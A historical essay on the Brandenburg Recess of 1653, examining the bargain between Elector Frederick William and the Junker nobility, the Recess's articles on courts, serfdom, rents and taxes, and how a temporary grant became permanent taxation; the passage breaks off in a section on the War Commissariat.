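# The Brandenburg Recess of 1653 and the Hohenzollern bargain with the Junker nobility

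## Who made the bargain of 1653, and what did each side need?

The Brandenburg Recess of 26 July 1653 was an agreement between Frederick William, Elector of Brandenburg, and the estates of his principality in north-eastern Germany. An Elector was one of the princes who elected the Holy Roman Emperor. The estates were a territory's assembly of nobles, prelates and towns, whose consent a ruler needed for new taxes. A recess was the written settlement that closed one of their meetings. In the 1653 recess, the estates granted several years of taxes, which the Elector wanted for soldiers, and he confirmed the nobility's courts, tax privileges and rights over the villagers on its land.

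Frederick William, later called the Great Elector, ruled from 1640 to 1688. His successors became kings of Prussia with one of the strongest armies in Europe, and historians long traced their power to the Recess of 1653. They held that it founded Prussian absolutism, under which the prince could tax, legislate and keep an army without the estates' consent. The introduction to *The Brandenburg Recess*, an English edition of the text from German History in Documents and Images, describes this view and rejects it. Hagen (1989), in *Seventeenth-Century Crisis in Brandenburg*, attacks it at length as the "compromise theory", which holds that the nobles traded their political rights for greater power over the peasantry. Hagen argues that earlier historians deduced what happened in the villages from political documents and hardly tested the deduction. Judging between the two accounts requires knowing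 something about the parties and how the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) had left them.

### The Elector's lands

Frederick William belonged to the Hohenzollern family, which had ruled Brandenburg since 1415. Brandenburg was relatively poor in resources and lay on both sides of the rivers Elbe and Oder, with Berlin near the middle. Its districts included the Altmark west of the Elbe, the Prignitz in the north-west, the Mittelmark around Berlin, the Uckermark to the north and the Neumark east of the Oder.

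The family's other lands did not border this core. The Duchy of Prussia, which the Elector held as a vassal of the Polish crown, lay far to the east on the Baltic. Cleves and Mark, his part of a disputed inheritance, lay far to the west. A rival claimant, the Count Palatine of Neuburg, held neighboring Jülich and Berg, and Dutch garrisons occupied the Rhine towns of Cleves. The Peace of Westphalia of 1648 added Halberstadt, Minden and Farther Pomerania, and a promise of Magdeburg once its administrator died. These gains were still disappointing. Johannes Kunisch, in Heinrich's 1990 essay collection *Ein sonderbares Licht in Teutschland*, explains that the Hohenzollerns had a sound legal claim to all of Pomerania after its ducal house died out in 1637. But Sweden took the larger part, including the important ports. Swedish troops stayed in Farther Pomerania until 1653, when the Elector gave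 up a wide strip along the Oder to get them to leave.

The preamble to the Recess lists the Elector's titles at length, and some of them, such as Stettin and Jülich, name places that other rulers held. The places he did hold did not form a state in the modern sense. Each had its own estates, and the editorial notes of German History in Documents and Images point out that the inhabitants had no common nationality but were Prussians, Clevelanders or Brandenburgers, and that the estates of Cleves and Prussia had made the Elector promise to appoint only natives to office there. Ernst Opgenoorth, also writing in Heinrich's collection, finds that the estates of the various territories never worked together, even to defend rights they had in common. The Elector therefore bargained with each set of estates separately, and the agreement of 1653 committed only Brandenburg.

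### Why he had to ask for money

The preamble lists the Brandenburg estates as "Prelates, Lords, Knights, and towns"; villagers had no seat. The knights had the most influence. They were the Junkers, the landed nobility east of the Elbe, who farmed large estates with the unpaid labour of their villagers.

An Elector's ordinary income came largely from his own lands, the crown domains. Before the war, by Hagen's figures, these brought in a little over 160,000 taler a year (the taler was the standard silver coin), while the household and court cost about 150,000. That left almost nothing for debts or troops. When earlier Electors overspent, they turned to the estates, which periodically took over the debts and raised taxes to pay them down. The estates had their own treasuries for this. The nobility's treasuries levied a direct tax on villagers, and the towns' separate treasuries drew on taxes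 such as a duty on beer. The estates therefore collected and administered the tax money as well as voting on the amount.

The nobles managed this well and the towns badly, partly because the nobles pushed a growing share of the princely debt onto the towns. In 1614 the nobility could still advance the government 210,000 taler, and in 1623 its two main treasuries were solvent. By then the urban treasuries owed about 2.5 million taler. Rich Junkers also lent to the Electors privately, in exchange for offices and the income from pawned crown lands. Hagen's later article, *Two ages of seigneurial economy in Brandenburg-Prussia*, cites research by Peter-Michael Hahn that puts this inner circle at 15 to 25 families.

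Villages were lightly taxed by later standards. At the 1624 rates, a typical large farm owed 2.25 taler a year in direct tax, about the price of three bushels of rye. From the Elector's point of view, Brandenburg raised far too little tax.

### How a Junker estate worked

Noble landlords in Brandenburg once lived mainly on rents. Population losses in the late Middle Ages ruined that income and left many village fields abandoned. From about 1470, as grain prices rose, the nobles began to farm on a large scale themselves, and by 1620 they were selling grain to western Europe through Hamburg and the Baltic ports.

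A lord first joined his family's old home farm to the abandoned fields and worked them as a single manor farm, separate from the villagers' strips. According to *Two ages of seigneurial economy*, little of this land came from occupied farms seized by force, though some enclosure began late in the sixteenth century.

The Junker also needed labour, above all plough teams. Villagers with full holdings, roughly 35 hectares or more, kept horses and oxen. Each of these households had to send a team to the manor to plough and haul without pay two or three days a week. Cottagers, who had small plots, did manual work instead.

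The manor also needed workers all year round, and the Junkers had the law changed in their favour. Under compulsory farm service (*Gesindezwangsdienst*), the sons and daughters of the larger farmers had to work at the manor for a year or more if their parents' farm could spare them. They received room and board and a low wage set by government statute.

The system was profitable because peasants worked the lord's land with their own teams. Draught animals cost a lord far more than human workers did, and a Junker who had to buy and feed all his own teams would have made little or no profit. At Stavenow, an estate in the Prignitz whose records Hagen has studied, the lord brought in the harvest of 1614 with only twelve oxen of his own. When a village farm stood empty, a lord therefore lost both its rent and a plough team.

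Under manorial jurisdiction, a lord's own court was the first to hear his villagers' cases. In 1710, the nearest date with a full count, nobles held jurisdiction over 64 percent of Brandenburg's 1,967 villages, the crown over 33 percent and town magistrates over the rest. The Elector was therefore a great landlord too, and he shared the Junkers' interest in tenants who worked and paid.

A lord had less power in practice than the list of his rights suggests. Villages sued their lords collectively in the decades before the war, and the Elector's higher courts heard the cases over the Junkers' objections and tended to hold dues to what was locally customary. Many villages had accepted the new labour services only on condition that their old grain rents did not rise. The Elector had his own reason to listen, because the villages paid his taxes. The nobles won the right in 1540 to buy out a farmer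 if they needed the site for a residence, and some abused it. Yet a land register of 1624 for the Mittelmark shows that they had absorbed only about 7 percent of the full farmers' land over the previous half-century. *Two ages of seigneurial economy* calls the result "a negotiated lordship".

### Subjection and strict serfdom

Older histories in English tend to call all these villagers serfs, which blurs a legal distinction that the Recess observed. Most of them lived in subjection (*Untertänigkeit*). They were personally free and held their farms by hereditary right, so a lord could not simply evict them, but they owed him rent and labour and were subject to his court. An ordinance of 1550 also limited their freedom by requiring the authorities to pursue any farmer who left without finding a substitute to work the holding.

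Strict serfdom (*Leibeigenschaft*) was harsher, but it prevailed only in the Uckermark and a few parts of the Neumark. Serfs there were tied to the lord's land by birth and could use their farms but had no secure right to keep them. Even free villagers in the Neumark were worse off than those west of the Oder. From 1572, their lords could keep children not needed at home in compulsory service until they married or set up their own household.

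### What the war did

Foreign armies occupied Brandenburg from 1626. Hagen collects the losses from older studies and warns that historians dispute the population figures.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Population of provincial towns, by 1640 | down 80 percent |
| Population of Berlin and its twin town Cölln, by 1640 | down 40 percent |
| Rural population, by 1640 | down 90 percent in the worst districts, 20 to 40 percent elsewhere |
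| Farms west of the Oder, 1652 | half deserted |
| Villagers holding farms on the crown domains, after the war | down by nearly half, from over 6,000 |
| Revenue from the crown domains, after the war | down by more than two-thirds, from over 160,000 taler a year |

Private estates must have suffered on a similar scale. Some recovery was under way before the Recess. In the Prignitz, only 373 farms and cottages were occupied in 1640. Almost 1,500 more were occupied by 1652, but this was still only 40 percent of the pre-war number.

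With so few people on so much land, anyone able to plough could choose where to do it. Lords and domain officials competed for settlers by offering free timber, livestock and reduced dues, and they bid against each other for hired hands. The maximum cash wage that the government allowed for the best-paid ploughmen on noble estates gives a rough measure of this competition. In the Altmark, the statute of 1635 set it 99 percent above the level of 1551, and in two districts of the Mittelmark, the rates of 1644 were 82 percent above it. Nobles helped set these legal ceilings, so the figures show what employers felt forced to concede. Actual earnings were probably higher, since workers also obtained shares of the harvest, cash gifts and keep for their own animals.

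Hagen adds a cause that earlier historians had overlooked. During the fighting the Junkers could not protect their villagers from plunder, and across wide regions the villagers stopped obeying them. According to the Altmark statute of 1635, country people moved from village to village as they pleased and rented other people's land while paying nothing to their rightful lords. Many had armed themselves. In the Uckermark, serfs left. The Elector restored the old law there by edict in 1643, but in 1644 and again in 1648 the local nobles reported that the runaways would not come back. According to a remark in the Elector's Privy Council, his circle of chief advisers, refugees from Brandenburg in Poland were laughing at those who had stayed behind.

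The Prignitz came closest to open revolt. In 1643 its villagers jointly sued over excessive rents, services and taxes in the high court in Berlin. Frederick William refused to tolerate the suit and said it looked like sedition. By 1646 villagers had formed armed bands to resist marauding soldiers, and the nobles feared that the bands would turn on them next. The bands were still armed two years later.

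Most of this evidence comes from edicts and nobles' petitions, and employers who petition for tougher laws have reason to exaggerate. Hagen concedes such defiance was probably not general, but thinks the government would hardly have legislated so often against something rare. The wage ceilings support his view, since the Junkers had nothing to gain from raising them.

### What the Elector wanted

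Neither Frederick William's father, George William, nor the Junkers had wanted to turn Brandenburg into a military power, and the country could not keep foreign armies out. Heinrich writes that when Frederick William succeeded his father in 1640, he had hardly any tax revenue, Swedish troops were in the country, and his own regiments were so unreliable that he had to dismiss them. One councillor wrote that the cart had sunk so deep in the muck that all of them together could not pull it out without great effort.

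The Elector rebuilt his army slowly. The military history site Weapons and Warfare puts his field army at 3,000 men in 1641–42 and 8,000 in 1643–46, while the reference publisher EBSCO gives his army as about 5,000 early in the reign. Neither has a figure for the early 1650s, but an order reported by Kunisch suggests how far the army then fell short of what a war required. In April 1655, with Sweden and Poland close to fighting, the Elector asked for a plan to recruit 4,000 cavalry, 6,000 infantry and 500 dragoons and maintain them for six months. The field army in the war that followed numbered 25,000.

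The peace of 1648 did not bring Elector Frederick William security, and his one attempt to use force before the Recess went badly. In June 1651 he sent troops into Berg against the Count Palatine of Neuburg in a quarrel over church property. The troops captured no more than a herd of cows, and by December he had accepted a settlement that left the property as it stood. The estates of nearby Cleves had forbidden local officials to help collect taxes for his army, and Opgenoorth observes that he was in no position to retaliate.

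By 1652, then, Frederick William needed money that would arrive every year, whether or not an enemy was already in the country. In a testament written for his heir in 1667, he reasoned that a prince who sat still while his neighbours fought would see his lands become the stage for their tragedies. He had seen in the Netherlands how an excise, a tax on goods sold and consumed, could raise revenue from everyone, and he hoped to introduce one throughout Brandenburg.

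### What the nobles wanted

The nobles' deputies persistently refused a general excise, which would have taxed their own households and ended their traditional exemption. They also had little interest in the Elector's foreign policy. When he tried early in his reign to make the estates share responsibility for a truce with Sweden, they declined. Opgenoorth describes the nobles' idea of their rights as comparatively unpolitical, in that they cared more about keeping their economic and social privileges than about having a say in government. He also cautions that the surviving record of these assemblies comes from the Elector's archive. Most of what the nobles said among themselves is lost, so historians have to infer their motives from what they told the Elector and what they did.

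In 1651 they complained that nobody could enforce the existing wage statute and that ploughmen and drivers had to be paid much more than it allowed. The Privy Council admitted to the Elector that it saw no remedy while workers were so scarce, unless all parts of the country agreed on a forceful means of coercion and applied it strictly.

The following year the Elector called together the Altmark and Mittelmark estates, hoping to persuade them to accept his tax plans, and the nobles answered with a list of grievances. They said that landlords had eased rents and labour services during the war so that villagers could bear the taxes, but that some villagers now denied owing any dues and were taking their lords to the appeal courts. The nobles accepted that everyone had a right to legal redress, but they wanted the government to back the manorial courts' rulings and to punish villagers who appealed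 without good cause, along with their lawyers.

This grievance also shows why the two sides' demands were hard to reconcile. Taxes and manorial dues came out of the same farms, so the more a villager paid towards the army, the less he had left for his lord. The Elector also competed with the nobles for settlers. The nobles protested that his officials were giving newcomers on the crown domains "far too many" years free of taxes and rents, and private landlords had to match the offer or lose settlers to the domains.

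## What did the Recess of 1653 promise?

### The tax the nobles refused

The nobles drew up their grievances of 1652 in response to a request for money. Frederick William wanted a general excise in both town and country. Ernst Opgenoorth, in Heinrich's collection, thinks this would have helped Brandenburg recover from the war. At the time, a fixed register divided each tax between the towns and the countryside. The countryside raised its share through the contribution (*Kontribution*), a direct tax on villagers' farms that exempted noble manors. Because so many farms were deserted, the remaining villagers paid more. An excise would have spread the burden more widely, but the nobles' deputies would not give up their exemption.

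The nobles could have accepted the excise and asked for a share in running it. A minority of noble deputies argued for this approach when the Elector proposed a stamp tax in 1683, but they lost. Opgenoorth finds no record of anyone making the same case for the excise.

When nobles invoked their privileges, the Elector's spokesmen routinely replied that necessity knows no law. If the country was in danger, the prince could override old rights to defend it. Christoph Fürbringer's *Necessitas und Libertas* (1985) examines how the two sides used such arguments at the diet of 1651–53, and Opgenoorth reports that its findings match his own impressions. He thinks the Elector stretched the idea too far by using emergencies to justify permanent institutions such as a standing army. But he also thinks that Frederick William honestly believed his lands were under constant threat, and that he was largely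 right.

The government had already made the nobles some concessions on labour. At the end of 1651 it announced that a new statute on workers and wages was coming. Until it appeared, masters could force servants who were finishing their compulsory term at the manor to stay for another year. Another edict of 1651, which Hagen also cites, let lords refuse their villagers permission to settle under a different lord unless they had "sufficient reason".

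### What the estates granted

The diet closed in Berlin-Cölln. Its settlement is in *Landtag zu Berlin-Cölln*, a 63-leaf file dated 26 July 1653 in the Geheimes Staatsarchiv Preußischer Kulturbesitz.

The estates granted a fixed sum for a fixed term in place of an excise. Historians usually give it as 530,000 taler over six years, but the Recess itself sets the term at six and a half years and is better evidence on this point than later summaries. The figure of 530,000 taler rests on later histories, because the German text, German History in Documents and Images' *Landtagsrezess*, and its English translation both have dashes in the preamble where the sum should be. The figure may not cover everything the estates promised, since the preamble also commits them to "even more" than the main sum.

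The grant of 530,000 taler over six and a half years came to about 82,000 a year. After their wartime losses, the crown domains yielded little more than 50,000 taler a year at best, so the grant brought the Elector more each year than his own lands did.

The estates promised to pay in good money, at 24 groschen to the taler. C. A. Macartney, whose English translation is reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, notes that the Elector had been debasing the currency for profit and had badly disturbed prices. In Article 63 Frederick William agreed to stop his mint at Michaelmas (late September), or by the end of October if it had not yet struck its full quota.

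### Old rights and new requests

According to the preamble, the estates had agreed to pay and "in return" asked the Elector to confirm everything his ancestors had granted them and to remedy their grievances. He did so in 72 articles. Many of these restate older law, so a privilege in the Recess was not necessarily new. They restate above all the "Reverses", the written assurances that earlier Electors had given the estates. Article 19 declared that the Reverses had the force of law, and other articles cite the Reverses of 1540 and 1572 and settlements of 1611 and 1615.

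The table compares the nobles' main requests with the Elector's answers. The requests about villagers come from Hagen, and the others from the Recess itself.

| What the nobles wanted | What they got |
|---|---|
| Support for the manorial courts, and punishment for villagers who appealed without good cause | First hearing for the lord's court, and prison for a villager who failed to prove a suit against his lord; appeals stayed open |
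| Punishment for those villagers' lawyers | Nothing |
| Power to evict "obdurate and disobedient" farmers | Eviction only for a grave offence, after a formal inquiry and a legal judgment |
| Help in recovering runaway serfs | Strict serfdom confirmed where it was customary; years of absence alone did not make a serf free |
| Full pre-war rents and services | Yes for the future, but reductions for the war years, and unpaid taxes came before private claims |
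| Fewer free years for new settlers on the crown domains | No; settlers there kept six tax-free years |
| Offices for natives of Brandenburg | Preference, with exceptions at the Elector's discretion |
| Vacant fiefs for noble families | Goodwill, but no binding promise |
| An end to the wartime duties on grain | No, but a promise not to raise them, except on a new canal |

### Courts and evictions

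Article 20 protected the manorial jurisdiction of lords, and likewise that of prelates and town councils. If a villager went straight to the Elector's judges, the judges had to send the case back to the lord's court, unless the lord had denied him justice. Once that court had ruled, the losing side could appeal or ask a higher court to quash the judgment. The German text adds a condition that the English version omits, which is that appellants still had to deposit money for the papers that sent the case up, where the Elector had already approved this custom.

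Other articles dealt with the higher courts. The Elector promised in Article 16 to appoint more staff to them, and Article 18 extended the right of appeal. Under Article 28, which favoured the nobles, a law officer of the crown could no longer proceed directly against a noble or imprison his villagers, but had to send the papers to the supreme court.

Under Article 22, a villager who sued his lord and failed to prove his case adequately was to go to prison, as a deterrent to others. Townsmen who sued their council risked punishment only if they had sued rashly, frivolously and maliciously, and the court could fine them instead of jailing them. On paper, a villager with a real grievance but weak evidence ran the same risk as a troublemaker. The courts seem to have been slow to apply the rule, since nobles were still complaining in 1683 that frivolous suits went unpunished.

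The nobles got much less than they wanted on evictions. A lord with his own court could expel a villager, but only for an offence that the German text describes in Latin as "grave and enormous". He had to state the cause, hold a formal inquiry and obtain a legal judgment, which Hagen takes to mean the assent of a higher court. According to the German text, the expulsion applied only within the lord's own jurisdiction, so the villager could settle elsewhere. Banishment from the whole country required the consent of the Elector, who could also reduce a penalty.

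The same article renewed the lord's right to buy out a farmer, with the limits set in 1540 and 1572. The lord had to live on his estate and have no other seat, and he had to pay the farm's assessed value in cash. A noble who already had a house therefore could not lawfully use this right to enlarge his fields.

### How a villager could prove he was free

Under Article 22, strict serfdom was also to remain "where it has been introduced and is the custom", which meant chiefly the Uckermark. Some of the serfs who had run away during the war had found new masters, and the nobles complained of people who had slipped away into "the liberty of new lords". A lord short of labour gained by taking in another lord's runaways, so the clause settled a quarrel among landlords as well as one between landlords and serfs.

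A runaway's best argument was prescription, the legal principle that exercising a right for long enough confers it. A man who had left the Uckermark in 1630 might claim in 1653 that living as a free man for more than twenty years had made him free. The Recess required more than the passage of time. He also had to show good faith, meaning that he had honestly believed himself free, and a title, which was a legal ground for his freedom such as a release. Alternatively, he could show that his lord had knowingly tolerated how he was living. The Latin wording leaves some doubt about how these conditions fit together, but a man who knew he had run away would have struggled to meet them.

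A villager who met the conditions could still lose, because the lord could raise exceptions, "particularly" ones arising from the war. The lord could presumably argue that the fighting had kept him from searching. Hagen concludes that the rule let masters bring back serfs who had escaped during the war, if they could find them.

Hagen points out that historians who suggest the Junkers used these rulings to enserf people who had always been free offer no evidence for it. The wording of the rulings also gives the suggestion little support. Someone who disputed his serfdom had to prove his case only where serfdom was customary, so a farmer in the Prignitz, where it was not, had nothing to prove. During the talks of 1652 the Privy Council had quoted scripture against turning free people into serfs, and both before and after the Recess the government heard appeals from villagers whom lords had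 wrongly claimed as serfs. The rule was weak where lord and villager disagreed about the custom of their village, because Article 20 presumably sent such disputes to the lord's own court first.

### Rents and empty farms

The Elector agreed with the nobles that any relief a lord had granted out of pity during the war did not affect his right to his ordinary rents and services.

The Elector sided with the villagers over rent from the war years. Under Article 36, a landlord could not claim rent for any year in which a farm had stood derelict, and villagers who had stayed were to have substantial reductions. The Elector cited his own example, as he had given his tenants on the crown domains complete relief for most of those years. Hagen reads this as an appeal to private landlords to do the same, but the German wording is stronger and requires that villagers receive the reductions. Another rule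 gave unpaid taxes precedence over private claims on a farm, so the Elector's claim came first.

Article 41 protected farmers who had stayed on their land through the war and helped carry the common burden. It barred lords from evicting them or replacing them with people of unknown origin. Foreigners could take over the farms of people who had left. The Elector told the estates that they had no reason to object, since this was to their advantage. Settlers who took on certain derelict places on the crown domains were exempt from tax for six years, but they still owed the pastor and sexton either dues in kind or the use of some land.

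Article 37 made nobles who took over derelict holdings pay the tax on them. This mattered to the Elector because villagers' farms were taxable and manor land was not. Without this rule, the country's tax base would have shrunk each time a lord added an empty farm to his manor. Article 40 was less favourable to the villagers. It required a man obliged to return to his old farm, and to his lord's jurisdiction, to accept a temporary holding while his own was made ready.

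These provisions strengthened the lords' position in several ways, and nobody had asked the villagers about any of them. But where a noble's demand threatened the farms that paid the contribution, the Elector tended to refuse it or attach conditions. Together, the provisions hardly amount to the abandonment of the villagers to noble abuse that Hagen finds in older accounts.

### The Neumark settlement

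The Recess was an agreement with the estates of the Altmark and Mittelmark. Less than a month later, on 19 August 1653, the government concluded a separate agreement with the nobility and towns of the Neumark, where villagers were already worse off. By custom, one son had to succeed his father on the farm. If a farmer had two able sons, the lord could now force the second to take over an abandoned holding. He could do the same to able-bodied lodgers, who lived in other people's houses and worked for wages. They were supposedly enjoying an easy life "in these times of low prices".

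The settlement also covered the meals villagers received on the days they worked for the manor. The nobles found this "onerous feeding" too expensive, and the government approved their proposals for substitutes, which Hagen describes as more or less unpalatable.

It is doubtful whether any of this brought in more workers. The August agreement shows that talks with the Polish government about the return of villagers who had fled to Poland had made no progress. Harsher terms gave those who remained another reason to leave. The lords also did not get everything they might have wanted. Many farms in the Neumark owed no more than two days of labour a week, and a separate edict of 1653 for the district forbade introducing strict serfdom where it was not customary.

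### Offices, churches and fiefs

The first ten articles of the main Recess concern religion. The Elector, a Calvinist whose subjects were mostly Lutherans, promised not to press anyone to give up the Lutheran faith. He also promised to keep appointing members of both churches to office. These promises covered only the two main Protestant churches. Catholics, Anabaptists and several smaller groups could not worship even in private. Jews could trade only at public fairs, where they had to report to the local magistrate, and could not have permanent homes or synagogues.

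In Article 3 the Elector let the estates keep their patronage over parishes, which was the right to choose the pastor and, with due process, to remove him. Where a Junker held this right, he appointed the villagers' pastor as well as judging them and using their labour.

Article 11 dealt with public office. Frederick William wanted to employ whomever he thought fit anywhere in his lands, but the Brandenburgers wanted the same promise about employing natives that Cleves and Prussia had already won. He agreed to prefer natives for high offices and church benefices, and to favor nobles in particular for the benefices. Able sons of deceased office-holders would have an advantage over foreigners, although office did not become hereditary. He also agreed to bar people from Prussia and Cleves from posts in Brandenburg as long as their own territories excluded Brandenburgers.

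But he kept the right to appoint well-qualified outsiders who had served him or the country well, and said that he could not be bound on this point. For a ruler who wanted officials loyal to himself rather than to one territory's nobility, this broad exception may have been worth more than what he gave up by making the promise.

Nobles held many of their estates as fiefs from the Elector, and a fief returned to him if no male heir was entitled to it. In Article 31, the Elector agreed that new grants would also cover the holder's brothers and their sons, and that more distant male relatives could apply for inclusion. This made estates much less likely to return to him.

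The nobles also wanted vacant fiefs to stay in noble hands. The Elector said he was inclined to give them to nobles and other native families, but he would not rule out burghers who had served him loyally or give up his right to add a fief to his own domains. He argued that this was no time to renounce that right, because so many noble estates lay empty. He added that he could not remember a vacant fief ever going to the domains, whereas many valuable properties had passed from the domains to nobles. Macartney still judges the article very favourable to the nobles on balance, mainly because of its terms on inheritance rather than vacant land.

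### Tolls and salt

Several articles protected the nobles' financial interests. Under Article 52, prelates, lords and knights could export grain that they or their tenants had grown, along with surplus wine, cattle, wool and other estate produce. They could bring back wine, food and other goods for their own needs free of duty. Exporting their tenants' grain let nobles act as dealers for a whole village. This must have been unwelcome in the towns, whose merchants the Junkers had long bypassed by selling directly to buyers abroad.

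The nobles' tax exemption was never complete. They had paid a duty on exports of grain, their main export, since 1569, and they had to pay the new duty like everyone else who sent grain abroad. The estates asked the Elector to abolish the grain duties that Sweden had introduced during the war, but he refused in Article 65, citing an imperial edict of 1456. He promised only not to increase them, and he reserved the right to charge what he liked on the canal then under construction between the Oder and the Spree.

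Article 62 freed the nobles from the salt tax. They could buy salt wherever it was cheapest, such as Lüneburg or Stettin, and bring it home. The exemption covered salt for their households, sheep and dairy farms. The carriers needed papers showing where the salt was going, and a noble who sold any of it lost the privilege for life. A noble's widow and orphaned children kept the privilege after his death. Article 61 exempted knights and duty-free towns from import duty on millstones, although the crown had a monopoly on trading in them.

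None of these exemptions was large by itself, but like the nobles' refusal of the excise, they followed the principle that a noble household should not pay ordinary taxes on what it consumed.

### Consultation, and what the agreement left out

Only Article 14 gave the estates a general say in government. The Elector promised to take no important step affecting the country's welfare without first informing them and hearing their advice. He also needed their consent for alliances that would or might involve his subjects. He would call a meeting for such matters and list his proposals in the summons so that deputies knew them in advance.

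Macartney writes that the article on war and peace should, by modern standards, have been the most important in the Recess, but that it had no effect from the start. He does not blame the Elector alone, because the estates had long since stopped trying to influence foreign policy except by objecting to the taxes that wars required. The text of the Recess supports his view. It gives war and peace a single short article, while its articles on courts, fiefs, tolls and debts go into minute detail, down to which trees crown employees could fell on noble land.

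On paper, the Recess gave the nobles a right of consent to alliances. They did not sign away their political rights, although the compromise theory might lead one to expect that they did. They granted a tax for six and a half years, with no provision for it to continue, and Article 51 dealt with ending some emergency levies, in whole or in part. No article set up a standing army or fixed its size, and the preamble recorded the grant without mentioning soldiers.

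The estates were to continue to exist. The Elector could impose a general ban on exports of grain, hops, cattle or hemp only in urgent need and after consulting their representatives. He promised to call a committee of the estates at the end of February 1654 to settle the question of the coinage.

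## How did a grant for a few years become a permanent tax?

The grant of 1653 ran out around the beginning of 1660, counting from the date of the Recess. The nobles had reason to think that the Elector would then have to come back to them for more. But by 1660 he had been at war for nearly five years and had an army that could collect taxes without their agreement.

### The imperial recess of 1654

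Frederick William's first new argument for taxation came from the Holy Roman Empire. As an Elector he had a seat in the Imperial Diet, the assembly of the Empire's princes and free cities. On 17 May 1654, less than ten months after the Brandenburg Recess, the Diet at Regensburg ended its session with its own recess. Its articles on defence appear in German History in Documents and Images' *The “Youngest Recess” [jüngster Reichsabschied] of the Imperial Diet*. The princes and cities complained that armed parties had kept attacking parts of the Empire since the peace of 1648, above all along the Rhine and in Westphalia. They renewed a 1555 order under which the territories of each region, or circle, raised troops together.

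Article 180 was the most useful to a prince with reluctant taxpayers. It obliged all subjects, without exception, to help their ruler man and maintain fortresses and garrisons "as needed". The Empire's two highest courts were to refuse any lawsuit against the order. This closed off one way for estates to appeal to a higher authority against their prince. The estates of Cleves had sent a delegation to the Emperor and the Diet as recently as August 1653.

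These articles are worded more narrowly than a warrant for absolutist standing armies, though the editors note that historians have interpreted them that way. Article 180 covers fortresses and garrisons but does not mention an army on campaign. It names no sum and leaves open who decides what is needed. In Article 14 of the Brandenburg Recess, the Elector had promised to hear the estates' advice on important matters, and nothing in the imperial text released him from this. The articles did give him an answer to estates that refused to pay for defence at all, since after 1654 they could dispute the amount but could hardly deny the obligation.

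### Paying for the Northern War

The grant of 1653 could not have supported the 25,000 men Frederick William fielded in the Northern War of 1655–60. At 82,000 taler a year, it came to little more than 3 taler per man. By Hagen's figures, in 1644 a skilled ploughman could legally earn up to about 9 taler a year in cash, plus his keep.

The Elector therefore took more from the country than the agreement of 1653 allowed, chiefly by raising the contribution. Villages that had only begun to recover from the last war now had to pay for this one. At Stavenow, the number of occupied farms and cottages had risen back to 62 percent of its 1614 level by 1649, but had fallen to 51 percent by the next count. Hagen believes that plunder and destruction set back the rest of Brandenburg about as badly.

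The estates had been able to stop earlier levies because they collected the taxes as well as voting on them. Schmoller (1921), in *Preußische Verfassungs-, Verwaltungs- und Finanzgeschichte*, traces this control to 1549, when Elector Joachim II, deep in debt, handed them the entire tax administration and a kind of share in the government. Schmoller describes the prince of this period as simply the largest country squire in the land.

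Frederick William hired soldiers with whatever money he had from the grant, his domains and foreign allies. When the money ran short, he told the estates how much more he required, and if they would not agree, he could send the soldiers to collect it. The proceeds paid the soldiers, who could then collect the next tax. The estates could still refuse their consent, but a refusal no longer left the Elector without an army.

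The grant of 1653 helped Frederick William start this cycle, but it was too small to start it alone. The war mattered more, because it gave him a reason to hire thousands of men at once and demand money faster than any diet could vote it. In Brandenburg the threat of force may often have been enough. The best-known cases of violence against leaders of the estates come from Cleves and the Duchy of Prussia.

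### The militia dispute of 1656

In 1656 the Elector looked for cheaper ways to defend Brandenburg while his army was fighting elsewhere. He urged the nobles to arm themselves and serve in person, as fief holders traditionally did, and to let him form militias of villagers.

The nobles replied that two-thirds of them were too poor to equip themselves. They said they were already paying heavy taxes "through their subjects", because villagers who paid the contribution could not also deliver their full rents and labour services. They were even less willing to see the villagers armed. They said the peasants had become "more and more desperate because of so many tax levies" and, if given weapons, would refuse to pay their taxes and stop working for the manor altogether.

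The nobles had not had this fear a generation earlier. When foreign troops first passed through in 1620, the authorities gave weapons to the farmers of the Altmark, who returned them without incident once the danger was over. Since then the Prignitz villagers had formed their armed bands. In the same year as the militia dispute, the government announced the arrest of the men who had led resistance there to rents, taxes and auxiliary military services. People from one village were still going to the local jail for such resistance in 1658.

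Some villagers preferred to join the army. Recruiters used farmers' anger about taxes and requisitions to get them to enlist. Nobles and the Elector's own officials protested that the land was losing its farmers, and the Elector forbade the practice by edict in 1656.

The nobles had good reasons for their answer, but it left the country with only hired soldiers to defend it. A militia of villagers, or a cavalry of landowners serving at their own expense, would have been poorly suited to collecting taxes from other villagers and landowners. Hired soldiers had no such ties to the people they taxed, and they depended on the Elector for their wages.

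### Peace without disarmament

When the war ended in 1660, Frederick William dismissed only part of his army. The estates' permanent committee and several diets refused to continue the contributions and asked him to send the remaining troops home. They had a strong case under the terms of 1653, since the grant had expired and the enemy had gone.

In January 1662 Frederick William answered that the preservation of his lands depended, after God, on arms. He continued his wartime practice of telling the estates what he required and then collecting it, sometimes by force. In July 1666 the deputies gave him another written protest, on which he wrote tart comments. A few days later he told them that the burden was "unavoidable" in the present circumstances, for "our safety and welfare".

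This was the old argument from necessity, but the Elector was now using it in peacetime. The estates could expect a levy against an actual enemy to end with the fighting, but a tax justified by the danger that a neighbour might one day attack had no end date.

He disregarded Article 14 in other matters too. The Recess had offered settlers six tax-free years only on the crown domains. After the war, without consulting the estates, he decreed "by virtue of princely power and sovereign authority" that anyone who rebuilt a deserted farm anywhere in Brandenburg should have six years free of taxes, rents and the quartering of soldiers. This cost private landlords six years of income from each new tenant. The nobles protested that nobody could deny them their rents and services against their will. They also predicted that foreign settlers would exhaust the soil and "disappear into the dust" when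 the free years ended, and they wanted each foreign settler to pay a deposit. The government ignored the nobles and kept the rule.

The textbook *A History of Western Society* instead dates the bargain to 1660, when the Elector supposedly persuaded the Junkers to accept taxation without consent in exchange for confirming their privileges. This is hard to reconcile with the diets of the early 1660s, which refused the tax and asked for the soldiers to be dismissed. The nobles had granted a limited sum in 1653, and after 1660 the Elector kept collecting without a new agreement.

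Opgenoorth argues that the two sides in these exchanges were fighting about money and what to do next, and seldom about abstract constitutional principles. He thinks historians who admired Prussian absolutism and those who regretted it have both exaggerated the depth of the conflict and overlooked how often the parties were ready to compromise. The Brandenburg case supports him up to a point, because the Elector never abolished the estates' right to consent to taxes. Diets still met and deputies still submitted complaints, but the estates could no longer stop a tax by refusing it.

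### The War Commissariat

Troops who stayed on in peacetime needed pay, food, fodder and quarters all year round. By 1688, some 2,000 soldiers and their families were living in burghers' houses in Berlin. The Elector assigned the army's upkeep to the War Commissariat, his own officials for military supply and taxes. Claus Ernst von Platen, who died in 1669, was his General War Commissar.

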